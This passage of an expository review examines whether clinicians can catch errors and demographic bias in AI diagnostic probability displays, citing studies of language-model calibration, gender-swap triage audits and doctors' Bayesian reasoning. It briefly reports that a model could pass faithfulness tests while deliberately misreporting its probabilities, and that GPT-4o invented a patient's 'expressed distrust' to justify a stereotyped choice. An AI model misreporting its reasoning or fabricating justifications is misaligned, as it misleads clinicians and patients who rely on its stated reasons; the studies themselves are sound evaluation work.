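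The doctor in this example knows which group to watch, but in practice a clinician might wonder about sex, age, ethnicity, weight, language and many other characteristics. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit method on synthetic patients with 15 such characteristics. If an auditor tested an unbiased model for 15 independent characteristics at the 5% level, without adjusting for the number of tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. Roy and colleagues use a statistical correction for this, but a clinician relying on impressions has no such correction.

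They also warn that an audit that finds nothing prints the same result whether there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. Similarly, a doctor who has seen no missed cases among 20 test-negative patients from the group may have seen too few patients to find one. If the true rate of missed cases is 10%, this will happen 12% of the time by chance.

### Missed cases that never come to light

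The calculation so far assumes that the doctor eventually learns every patient's diagnosis. Patients with a positive result usually have further tests, but those the doctor judges healthy tend to go home, and few are followed up. If they become ill later, they may see another doctor or go to another hospital.

This can hide the error completely. If the true rate is 10%, six or seven of the 66 test-negative patients have the disease. If only three in ten missed cases come to light, the doctor hears of about two, the number expected if the model's 3% is right. Counting only the patients who return would overestimate the disease rate, because people with persistent symptoms are more likely to come back.

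Differences in follow-up can also create an apparent bias. Suppose the model's true miss rate is 10% in two groups, but 60% of missed cases come to light in the first group and 30% in the second. The doctor will see miss rates of 6% and 3%, and may wrongly conclude that the model serves the first group worse. The second group is actually worse off, because more of its missed cases stay hidden.

Heart failure in obese patients shows how much follow-up may be necessary. Mbony and Fonkem (2026), in *The natriuretic peptide blind spot in obesity-related heart failure*, note that some patients with peptide levels below the usual thresholds have abnormally high pressures in the heart, particularly during exercise. A routine return visit could miss this. In a study summarised by I.M. Matters, researchers could count the cases the blood test had missed because they measured those pressures with a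 catheter during exercise. No clinic would perform that procedure on every patient with a reassuring result just to check an AI system.

### Errors that one patient can expose

The sample sizes apply to errors of degree, where 3% and 10% are both believable. Clinicians can spot some cruder errors from a single patient, without follow-up. For example, if a model lowered the probability of heart failure after a high BNP result, a clinician could object at once because the change contradicts medical knowledge about what a high BNP means.

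Clinicians can also spot a shift that is far too small. If a positive result on a test with a likelihood ratio of 9 raised the probability only from 20% to 21%, a clinician with even a rough idea of how informative the test is would see that this is wrong. They could not see the error from the final figure of 21% alone.

The better clinicians know how much a result should shift the probability, the smaller the mistakes they can notice. In the example of the wrong weight, the model's likelihood ratio for a negative result is 0.11 and the correct one is 0.44, a fourfold difference. For BNP in obesity, the difference is a little under threefold. A doctor who knows only that a negative result should lower the probability will miss both errors.

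Even a crude error in one patient's case does not establish subgroup bias. If the patient is a woman, for example, the model might make the same mistake with men.

### Changing only the patient's group

One way to find out is to rerun the case with only the sex, ethnicity or other group attribute changed. Researchers often test language models this way. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), clinicians wrote case descriptions in a fixed format, and researchers asked models to suggest possible diagnoses for a male and a female version of each. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites audits of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of answers across five commercial models.

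A clinician should not rely on a single rerun, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues ran ACTMED at a setting that makes its answers vary. In the study of sex bias in clinical reasoning, the researchers repeated every request ten times. A change in 10% of answers after a swap would be weak evidence that the swap had an effect if 10% also changed when the researchers repeated the request unchanged.

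A belief display makes the comparison more informative, because it shows whether two versions of a patient differ in the prior or in the shift. For the errors in this section, the results would be:

| Source of error | Patient in the group | Attribute changed | Difference on the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point too low | 10% → 50% | 30% → 79% | Prior only |
| Test less sensitive in the group | 20% → 3% | 20% → 3% | None |
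| Faulty device | 20% → 3% | 20% → 3% | None |
| Group tested less often | Starts at 10% | Starts at 18% | Prior |
| Testing stops too early | 10%, no test | 30%, test recommended | Prior and next test |

Comparing two versions of the patient is most useful for finding errors in the prior that a single display hides. It also reveals a missing test, because the system recommends the test for the second version but not for the first.

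A difference between groups does not prove bias. If the disease affects 10% of one group and 30% of the other, a model should give them different starting probabilities. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman but slightly low for a man by the usual standard, so it should affect their probabilities differently.

In the row for the less sensitive test, the model passes the check but is wrong about the group. A corrected model would show 10% for one version and 3% for the other, and a clinician who treated every difference as bias would reject the better model.

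The check also depends on changing the right details. A model may treat a group differently because of details associated with membership, such as insurance type or neighbourhood, even if it isn't given the patient's ethnicity. Roy and colleagues tried a related check that altered such stand-in details in their synthetic data. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when they gave it the wrong list of details, it identified none of 48, and nothing in its output indicated the failure.

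An auditor needs to know what happened to the patients to decide whether a difference is harmful. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes one triage audit that used patient outcomes. The audit found harmful changes in priority when the case mentioned psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age or substance use, but none from race, language or insurance.

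## Are the displayed probabilities sound, and do they vary by patient group?

The worked examples so far assumed a model that follows Bayes' rule, but a language model like the one behind ACTMED may not. Displaying its probabilities is useful only if they change as the evidence warrants, which researchers can test without involving clinicians.

### Do the probabilities follow Bayes' rule?

An early test used GPT-4. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave it five short cases and asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. They ran each case 100 times. These are GPT-4's median answers for the four clinical cases, with the reference range in brackets:

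| Case | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 72% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 25% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 1% (0.2–0.3%) | 8% (3–9%) | 0.2% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 3% (1–4%) | 69% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–3%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 26% (0–1%) | 90% (0–8%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

The fifth case was a basic statistics question, and GPT-4 answered it correctly almost every time, so its errors probably came from the medical inputs rather than the arithmetic. Weisenthal (2023) similarly found in *ChatGPT and post-test probability* that ChatGPT made more errors with Bayes' rule when the prompt mentioned Covid and a cough than when it used letters such as A and B.

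Converting the percentages to odds shows where each answer went wrong. In the ischaemia case (reduced blood flow to the heart), GPT-4's starting estimate of 3% was right, but it raised this to 69% after a positive result. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 72, whereas the reference ranges imply 2 or 3. GPT-4 also raised the probability after a negative result, from 3% to 5%, the same kind of contradiction as in the ACTMED paper's invented creatinine example.

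In the breast cancer case, GPT-4's final probability of 8% is within the reference range, but it is the result of two errors that happened to cancel. The starting probability was three to five times too high, and GPT-4 then gave the positive result too little weight (a likelihood ratio of about 9, where the reference ranges imply roughly 15 to 33). A clinician who saw only the 8% would have no reason to object. A belief display would reveal both errors to a clinician who knew the right figures.

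In the last case, the patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms, which is not an infection. The question described this as a urinary tract infection, and GPT-4's estimates fit that label.

More recent models still give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each task had 200 patients, and the researchers asked each question five times. One check compares a model's overall estimate with the one implied by its estimates for subgroups. Suppose a model gives a patient of unknown age a 35% chance of heart disease, but gives 40% if the patient is over 50, 10% if not, and even odds that the patient is over 50. The last three numbers imply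 25%, so the four estimates cannot all be right. The language models' inconsistencies were typically much larger than those of a conventional statistical model trained on the same kind of data, and no language model was consistently the best.

The order in which results arrive should also not affect the final probability. The three invented tests used earlier lead to 82% in any order. Hsu and colleagues observed that language models often stick to their first diagnosis, which suggests that order does affect them, but a direct test would have to present the same results in different sequences. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It introduces Decision2Care, a system that gives a probability for every candidate diagnosis after each step. Changing the order of the answer options, the wording of the questions and the format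 of the record moved its accuracy by about two percentage points at most. That is reassuring about phrasing, but the study did not vary the order of the evidence.

There is also no agreed way to score belief shifts. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) suggests a five-point scale that accounts for the direction and strength of the evidence, base rates, and whether the model counts related findings twice. A model that shifts its probability in the wrong direction scores 1 and one that substantially overreacts scores 2, so GPT-4's jump from 3% to 69% would get a 2.

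### Do they match patients' diagnoses?

Probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about patients. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, checked the starting probabilities of two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, against physicians' chart reviews of 660 hospital patients. The models estimated the probability of sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure from vital signs and laboratory values.

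The models' stated percentages barely distinguished patients with a disease from those without it. When comparing a random patient with the disease to a random patient without it, the models gave the first a higher probability 51% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. A conventional classifier trained on the same records did better on all three diseases.

Calibration was also poor, and strangely unstable. Gao and colleagues measured the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. For heart failure, which 11% of the patients had, Llama3-70B's gap was 77 percentage points, so its stated probabilities must have averaged close to 90%. The gap fell to 1 point when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, and by nearly as much when they added race or ethnicity instead. Mistral-7B's gap stayed at 58 or 59 points with or without these details.

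A model can bring its calibration error close to zero by giving every patient a probability of about 11%, which doesn't distinguish one patient from another, so the Llama result is not good news. The study compared prompts with and without the patient's sex. It did not compare the errors for men with those for women, so it did not measure subgroup bias. The result does show that adding one detail can greatly change a language model's starting probabilities for reasons that have little to do with medicine.

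Both models are either small or old. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues warn that simpler models do not produce stable posteriors, and they describe ACTMED's output as "uncertainty-calibrated diagnostic probabilities". With GPT-4o, however, the average probability for the Pima women was nearly 30 points too high.

Decision2Care did better at ranking its answers by reliability. Bao and colleagues ran it on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, and its final diagnosis was right 86.5% of the time. In the half of cases where its confidence was 0.70 or more, it was right 98.5% of the time. They treat this confidence as a ranking score, so a displayed 0.70 does not mean a 70% chance, and they say its calibration still needs checking in the hospital that would use it.

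### Does the number reflect what drove the answer?

A clinician who looks for bias in a displayed probability assumes that the probability is related to what the model recommends. Yamin and colleagues tested this assumption by asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. If the model gives two patients the same 40% probability of disease but diagnoses it in only one, and that patient really is more likely to have it, then the decision contains information that the 40% leaves out.

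Yamin and colleagues found information missing from the stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the amount varied. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In most combinations, the decisions shifted in the expected direction as the stated probability rose. So for the stronger models, the stated probability is a decent but incomplete summary of what the model can extract from the case. The researchers add that a model could pass their tests and still misreport deliberately.

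ACTMED avoids part of this problem because it applies its rules directly to the stated probability. Whatever the language model leaves out of that number is unavailable to both the system and the clinician.

A second way to test faithfulness is to remove a piece of evidence and see whether the answer changes. In Decision2Care, results for lipase and amylase (two enzymes that a damaged pancreas releases) raised the probability of pancreatitis by 0.42 on average in patients who had it. When Bao and colleagues deleted those results from 37 such cases, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. Removing any other source of information from these cases made no difference. In these cases, the evidence that raised the probability was also the evidence the diagnosis depended on.

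The same method explained the system's confident mistakes. Decision2Care was wrong with a confidence of at least 0.70 in four admissions. In each, a single imaging report had raised its confidence from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. Without that report, the system diagnosed three of the four patients correctly. The fourth patient had pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the system treated that cautious phrase as a diagnosis.

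This is the best evidence so far that a record of how the AI's probabilities changed can help somebody find an error. But the researchers already knew which four diagnoses were wrong when they looked, and a clinician with a new patient would not have that information. A clinician who questioned every large jump after a scan would mostly be questioning correct updates, because across all the admissions, new evidence changed the leading diagnosis from wrong to right in 22.7% of cases and from right to wrong in 0.7%.

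One of Decision2Care's errors would have been obvious at once, because it started with an 89% probability of an inflamed gallbladder in a patient who had recently had the gallbladder removed. The cause of the symptoms was a clot in the lungs, whose probability started at 5% and reached 96% after a chest CT.

Text is a less reliable guide than numbers checked by a removal test. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three language models summarised or revised 1,200 clinical documents. Under ordinary instructions, each preserved the original level of uncertainty less than half the time, and they turned roughly two in five of the statements they kept into definite claims. A belief display that lists evidence in words could likewise present a radiologist's "possible" finding as definite. The clinician would then be checking the model's update against a finding more certain than the one the radiologist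 reported.

Written reasons can also hide a stereotype. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, asked GPT-4o which of two patients was more likely to follow treatment: John, who is white, or Marcus, who is Black. It chose John and cited "expressed distrust" on Marcus's part, although the prompt didn't describe either man's behavior. In another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, they found justifications that openly cited a group's supposedly lower compliance. A clinician could object to an open stereotype like that on sight, but the invented distrust looks like an ordinary clinical observation, and only someone who checked it against the notes would find that it was made up.

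### Do the answers change with the patient's group?

That comparison comes from Jia and colleagues, who tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of Qwen3. They had the models assign words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to one of two groups of patients. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete stereotyping), the models averaged 0.38 overall and 0.61 for race. In a second task, the models had to choose between two people or groups, and about 66% of their valid answers followed the stereotype, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

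A word-association score is a poor basis for guessing how a model would update a disease probability. The prompts forced the models to choose between patients with no relevant difference, which a doctor would rarely ask for. The scores also did not consistently match the models' decisions. GPT-4o had the strongest possible association for health insurance, but its decisions leaned slightly the other way. The abstract says that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the odds ratios in the results are below 1, which means that they predicted fewer. As an explanation, Jia and colleagues suggest that obvious bias triggers the models' safety training.

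Experiments with medical cases are closer to what a belief display would show. In 2024, Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed bias by race and gender in four clinical uses. Omar and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025, giving nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social or demographic description. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, all nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced imaging more often when the patient had a high income.

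The imaging result matters most for ACTMED because it concerns which tests a patient is offered. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie, and found similar differences. For example, Qwen recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) is the gender-swap audit of emergency triage mentioned earlier. It tested models including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent about twice as often as the male version, and Gemini 3 Flash did so about 1.3 times as often. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super changed its answer most often, in 43.8% of pairs, but with a slight tilt against men.

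In the same audit, asking the models to reason step by step, as one would to display their reasoning, increased the number of changed answers in four of the five models and reduced agreement with human triage in all five. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated women as less urgent more often than the other models did, but when Young and Matthews compared its ratings with actual hospital admissions, its calibration differed by only 0.013 between men and women, so a subgroup audit that checked only calibration would have passed it.

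### How much of the change is noise?

Language models can give different answers when asked the same question twice, and they are also sensitive to almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured this sensitivity with DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers. Rewording one sentence while keeping its meaning changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

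They then re-examined an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on treatment decisions, and compared each effect with the effect of harmless rewording. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can detect bias, since it showed a clear gender effect when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

This weakens many of the results above, but not equally. Rewording should push answers up about as often as down, so a raw rate of changed answers, such as Nemotron's 43.8%, may be mostly noise. Noise does not easily explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 rated women as less urgent twice as often as men, or why the answers of Omar and colleagues' nine models shifted in consistent directions.

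Studies that add a detail instead of swapping one for another need particularly careful interpretation. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares a plain case with the same case plus a phrase such as "Requires interpreter at triage". But adding almost any personal detail can change a model's probabilities, as Gao and colleagues' heart failure figures show. The fairer comparison is with a case that has an irrelevant phrase added, which is one of Yang and colleagues' baselines.

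They also found that comparing probabilities is far more sensitive than counting changed answers. If a swap lowers a model's probability from 95% to 85%, its answer stays the same, so counting changed answers misses the shift. One measure they recommend is KL divergence, which ACTMED already calculates to choose tests.

### Does the same result move the probability differently?

The claim about ACTMED depends on how far the same test result moves the probability of disease in patients from different groups, which none of these experiments measured. They recorded triage levels, recommendations or final diagnoses, and a difference between groups in any of these can come from the probability before the test or from how far the result moved it.

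*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes one of the few comparisons that recorded a percentage, in which GPT-3.5 predicted a death rate of 56.5% for white patients and up to 62.3% for Black patients. These are again single predictions that don't show how a test result changed the probability.

The closest experiment on belief shifts is about occupations rather than disease. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) examines how evidence that a person performed surgery changes the probability that they are the doctor rather than the nurse, depending on whether the person is a man or a woman. The researchers planned to compare likelihood ratios between the sexes but could not for GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the models almost always assigned a probability of exactly zero to a nurse performing surgery. That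 makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so Bayes' rule requires a probability of 100% for both men and women, whatever the starting probability.

A version for disease would need test results that are informative but not decisive, so that the weights stay finite. Researchers would ask the AI for the probability before and after each result in a male and a female version of the patient, then compare the difference in weight with the difference that rewording alone produces. They would also need many repeats. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, for example, ran GPT-4o 100 times on each version of 50 real patient notes. To avoid mistaking a real biological difference for bias, the researchers could start with cases where sex should not affect the diagnosis, as *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*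 did with cases written by clinicians.

ACTMED would be convenient for testing this because its code and data are public, its hepatitis records include each patient's sex, and the experiment would need no clinicians or new patients.

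## Do clinicians know how far a test result should move a probability?

Clinicians need some idea of how far a test result should move a disease probability before they can object to how far an AI moved it. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether doctors know this, usually by giving them a test result and asking for the probability of disease.

### The question with the 2% answer

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students, residents and senior doctors at Harvard to estimate the chance that someone with a positive test result has a disease, knowing nothing about the person's symptoms. They were told that the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that the test has a false positive rate of 5%. NEJM CardioExchange's *“Numbers Traps” in Clinical Practice* (2011) reports that 11 of the 60 gave the right answer, 2%, while 27 said 95%.

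In a group of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people test positive. If the test misses nobody, the one person who is ill also tests positive, so the probability that someone with a positive result is ill is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Those who answered 95% had probably subtracted the false positive rate from 100%, which gives the share of healthy people who test negative.

Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014 with 61 students and hospital staff. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, 14 were right, including 6 of the 25 senior doctors and 2 of the 10 students, and the most common answer was again 95%. A doctor who expects 95% would probably think a display was broken if it correctly moved the probability from 0.1% to 2%.

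*How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies of this kind. In the 13 that reported how many participants calculated the posterior probability correctly, the proportion ranged from 0% to 61%. Most errors after a positive result were overestimates. In one study, 56% of participants thought disease was more likely after a negative result than before it. These participants moved the probability in the wrong direction, which should be the easiest error to spot on a belief display.

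The 1978 question may be unfair to doctors. In *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods Using Learning by Concept*, Brush, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out that the question describes screening for a rare disease, where nearly every positive result is false. Doctors usually test patients they already have some reason to suspect are ill.

### Estimates for ordinary patients

A later survey used more familiar cases. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, described four patients to 553 American primary care practitioners, just over half of them residents. The patients were a 35-year-old smoker with a fever and cough, a 45-year-old woman at a routine visit, a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, and a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain. These are the practitioners' median estimates,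 with the range supported by evidence in brackets:

| Possible disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 10% (1–4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–3%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

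All twelve medians were too high, and individual answers varied widely. After a positive mammogram, for example, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 80%. The practitioners said they would act on their estimates. After a positive stress test, 78% would treat the woman with chest pain for ischaemia, although her true probability of having it was at most 11%.

Morgan and colleagues then calculated the likelihood ratio that each practitioner had in effect applied. A clinician can do the same for a model by using a belief display.

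| Result | Ratio from evidence | Median, all practitioners | Middle half of residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray positive | 2.6 | 4.8 | 2.3–11 |
| Chest X-ray negative | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.12–0.67 |
| Mammogram positive | 13–33 | 44 | 9–196 |
| Mammogram negative | 0.05–0.24 | 1.0 | 0.47–1.26 |
| Stress test positive | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 8–81 |
| Stress test negative | 0.51–0.56 | 0.6 | 0.17–1.0 |
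| Urine culture positive | 9 | 9 | 1.9–44 |
| Urine culture negative | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.02–0.58 |

Some of these medians are very good, but each display is read by one person, and the last column shows how much individuals differed. For a positive urine culture, a quarter of the residents applied a ratio below 1.9, which would make the test nearly useless, and another quarter applied one above 44. In the earlier example of a mis-sized shift, the model used a ratio of 0.11 for a negative result when 0.44 was correct. Both figures lie within the middle half of the residents' replies for a negative urine culture, so whether anyone objected to the wrong ratio would depend largely on which resident saw it.

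The spread comes partly from residents giving round numbers. Two residents may mean much the same thing when one lowers a probability from 25% to 5% and the other lowers it from 25% to 0%. The first applies a likelihood ratio of 0.16, while the second applies 0.003 if 0% is counted as 0.1%, as Morgan and colleagues did.

The error on the stress test is harder to excuse. The typical practitioner gave the result about eight times too much weight and ended at a 70% probability of disease, almost exactly where GPT-4 ended on a similar question. A clinician who expects such a large shift would accept the same error from an AI and object to a correct shift.

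The estimates before testing were even worse, and Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the overestimation to them. Such errors make subgroup bias harder to detect, because the effects of age and sex often enter a model through the prior. A clinician who overestimates the probability of most diseases will think a model's prior for a group is too low whether it is too low or correct. These objections help to find bias only if clinicians raise them more often when the model is wrong than when it is right.

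Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul and found the same pattern. After a positive smear test for cervical cancer, the physicians' median estimate was 50%, while the reference answer was 0.14%. The reference answer for Covid is not reliable, however. It falls from about 50% to 0.04% after a negative PCR test, which would require a test that missed fewer than one infection in 2,000, and real PCR tests miss far more.

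### Judgement without numbers

One of the American practitioners remarked that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine", and doctors may handle test results better than their probability estimates suggest. *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* examined physicians' responses to real laboratory results and found that those who had thought disease unlikely tended to read an abnormal result as normal and do nothing more. That is often correct, since most abnormal results in healthy people are false alarms. But if a doctor and a model both start with too low a probability for some group, both will discount the same results, and the doctor will see no reason to object.

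Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, asked 153 surgeons to choose one of four responses to each of eight clinical scenarios. The surgeons averaged 3.0 on a four-point scale where higher scores meant more Bayesian reasoning, though the score varied with the scenario. A surgeon can choose a sensible response without knowing how far the probability should move, so this is only weak evidence that they could judge a belief shift.

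Clinicians' confidence matters as well as their accuracy. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, scored eight diagnostic problems in a way that separates people who are confidently wrong from those who know that they don't know. When shown a belief display, confidently wrong clinicians might reject a correct shift, while those who know that they don't know might accept any shift. As the title indicates, people with more clinical expertise and those more inclined to question their first answer had fewer misconceptions.

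### Teaching and practice

Brush and colleagues tested whether medical students could learn to make better estimates. They randomly assigned students to three groups, and 61 finished. The first group watched an 18-minute video about base rates, sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios, and saw three worked examples. The second worked through 27 written cases, each with a test result, and learned the most likely diagnosis after each. The third read briefly about the diseases.

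At least a day later, the students estimated the probability of disease before and after a test result in new cases. Brush and colleagues compared each student's shift with the shift Bayes' rule gives from that student's own starting estimate. The average discrepancy was 0.4 percentage points in the video group, 3.5 in the examples group and 4.3 in the reading group. The last two groups did not differ significantly.

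The 0.4 average understates the errors of students who had watched the video, because they moved their estimates 1.2 points too little on familiar diseases and 2.0 points too much on a new one, and these errors partly cancelled. They were also the only group given the tests' accuracy figures with the questions, so the figures may have helped as much as the teaching.

All three groups did surprisingly well, which may be partly due to the scoring. It did not penalize a student for starting at 60% when 30% was right, provided the shift from 60% was the right size. By contrast, the American survey compared every estimate with outside evidence, so a wrong starting point counted against the practitioner each time. Averaging across students also hides individual errors, as the medians for the urine culture did.

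The examples in this trial seem to have taught almost nothing. By contrast, *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* (Pighin, Ghin and Tentori, 2026) found that plain repetition worked as well as training. Its participants, 256 members of the British public, were given problems about a fictitious disease. In one problem, 10 people in 100 have the disease, and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 9 of the 90 healthy people. Participants were asked how many of those who test positive have the disease, and the answer is 8 out of 17.

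Everyone solved four such problems, practised on six others the next day, and then tried the original four again. One group practised on plain text, another saw the important words highlighted, and a third watched an animation. The second and third groups also learned whether each answer was right. With plain text, accuracy rose from 35% to 60% on questions about positive results and from 43% to 74% on questions about negative ones. Most of the gain remained eight to ten days later. Neither highlighting nor animation was consistently better than practice on plain text.

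The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Pighin's participants had every number they needed on the screen, so they only had to work out which ones to combine, and the same method solved every problem. The students who practised on examples had to know, for instance, how strongly a D-dimer test points to a clot in the lungs, and their 27 practice cases included no probabilities to learn this from.

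Feedback also differed. Suppose a student raised the probability of a clot from 30% to 90% when 60% was right. The student would learn only that a clot was the most likely diagnosis, and would have no reason to think 90% was too high. But Pighin and colleagues told two groups whether their answers were correct, and those groups improved no more than the one without feedback, so feedback cannot be the whole explanation.

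Pighin and colleagues also made a different comparison. They measured improvement on the same four problems and had no group that skipped the practice, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the problems. Their training didn't explain Bayes' rule or how to solve the problems, so their results don't count against the finding that explicit teaching helps.

Daily use of ACTMED would be more like the 27 cases. The clinician would see a shift and perhaps learn the diagnosis later, but would not learn what the probability should have been. Experience with the display might therefore do little to teach clinicians how far a result should move a probability, though Brush and colleagues suggest that students may need far more than 27 examples.

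### Showing the answer instead

Changing the format of the numbers can help more than a short course. Cosmides and Tooby gave the 1978 study's question to Stanford undergraduates, and 3 of 25 answered correctly. They then reworded it in natural frequencies, which are counts of people rather than percentages (one in every 1,000 Americans has the disease, and 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive). With this wording, 19 of 25 answered correctly, according to NEJM CardioExchange. Whiting and colleagues found five studies in which natural frequencies also helped health professionals or students.

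The largest comparison of formats among doctors is Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, a randomised trial with 874 participants. An invented patient had a 50% probability of an invented disease and then a positive result on a test with a likelihood ratio of 6, so the correct posterior was 86%. The doctors saw the test's accuracy in one of four forms:

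| Format | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text only | 11.8% |
| Text and a nomogram (a chart for converting the probability with a ruler) | 25.8% |
| Text and a tree of natural frequencies | 35.3% |
| Text and a graph of posterior against prior | 39.9% |

Few doctors who had only the text could use the likelihood ratio stated in it. Even with the best graph, three in five doctors were wrong.

A belief display would print 86% directly. Brose, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication*, tested a similar shortcut with 109 people, most of them from outside medicine. When a doctor in a video told them how many people with a positive result had the disease, 72% could repeat the figure, but 10% could work it out from the disease's frequency and the test's accuracy. Adding a diagram of all the numbers raised the 10% to 37% but lowered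 the 72% to 61%, so extra detail can make a directly stated answer harder to take in.

These results strongly support showing clinicians a computed posterior, provided that the computation is right, but they do not support the idea that clinicians will notice when it is wrong. Clinicians who are less able to estimate the shift themselves benefit more from a correct display but are also more likely to miss an error in it.

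A display could partly make up for clinicians not knowing how far a result should move a probability by showing the published likelihood ratio beside the one the model applied. A ratio of 21 beside a published range of 2 to 3 would look wrong even to someone who knew nothing about stress tests. ACTMED's developers would have to add the published ratios, including separate ones for any group in which the test works less well.

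### Knowledge about particular groups

The American and Turkish surveys compared replies with one reference answer or range for each case, and the teaching trial used one set of accuracy figures for each test. None of them can therefore show whether clinicians know that a test's accuracy varies with sex, age or ethnicity. BNP would be a good subject for a direct study, because researchers have already measured its lower sensitivity in obese patients. Clinicians could estimate the probability of heart failure after a negative result in two patients with the same prior probability, one obese and one not. The difference between each clinician's two estimates would show whether they allowed for the test's lower sensitivity in obesity.

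*Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan* comes closest, although its groups differ in disease risk rather than demography. Researchers interviewed 25 intensive care doctors about Pneumocystis pneumonia, a fungal lung infection, in patients with weak immune systems and acute respiratory failure. The doctors overestimated how common the infection was, in these patients generally and in the subgroup at highest risk. They also overestimated its probability after testing, typically by 22 percentage points for PCR and 27 for beta-D-glucan, a blood test. The five experts among them made the same mistake.

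The researchers then showed the doctors the study's results and asked again. The typical error fell to 2 points for the infection's frequency and to 3 points, now in the other direction, for each test. The improvement may not have lasted, since the doctors had only just seen the figures, but it suggests that figures for a specific kind of patient can correct expectations that were wrong despite the doctors' expertise.

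## Experiments that showed users how evidence moved a probability

Clinicians who cannot work out how far a test result should move a probability might still recognise when a model has moved it wrongly. To test this, researchers would have to show some users how each result changes the model's probabilities, withhold that display from others, and include cases that the model gets wrong. Studies have compared users with and without such displays since the early 1990s, but have rarely included cases with such errors.

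### INSITE and the anaesthetists

GLADYS, the Glasgow Dyspepsia system that Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones described in 1984, had an early form of belief display. It was a simple table that listed the findings for and against the system's conclusion about a patient.

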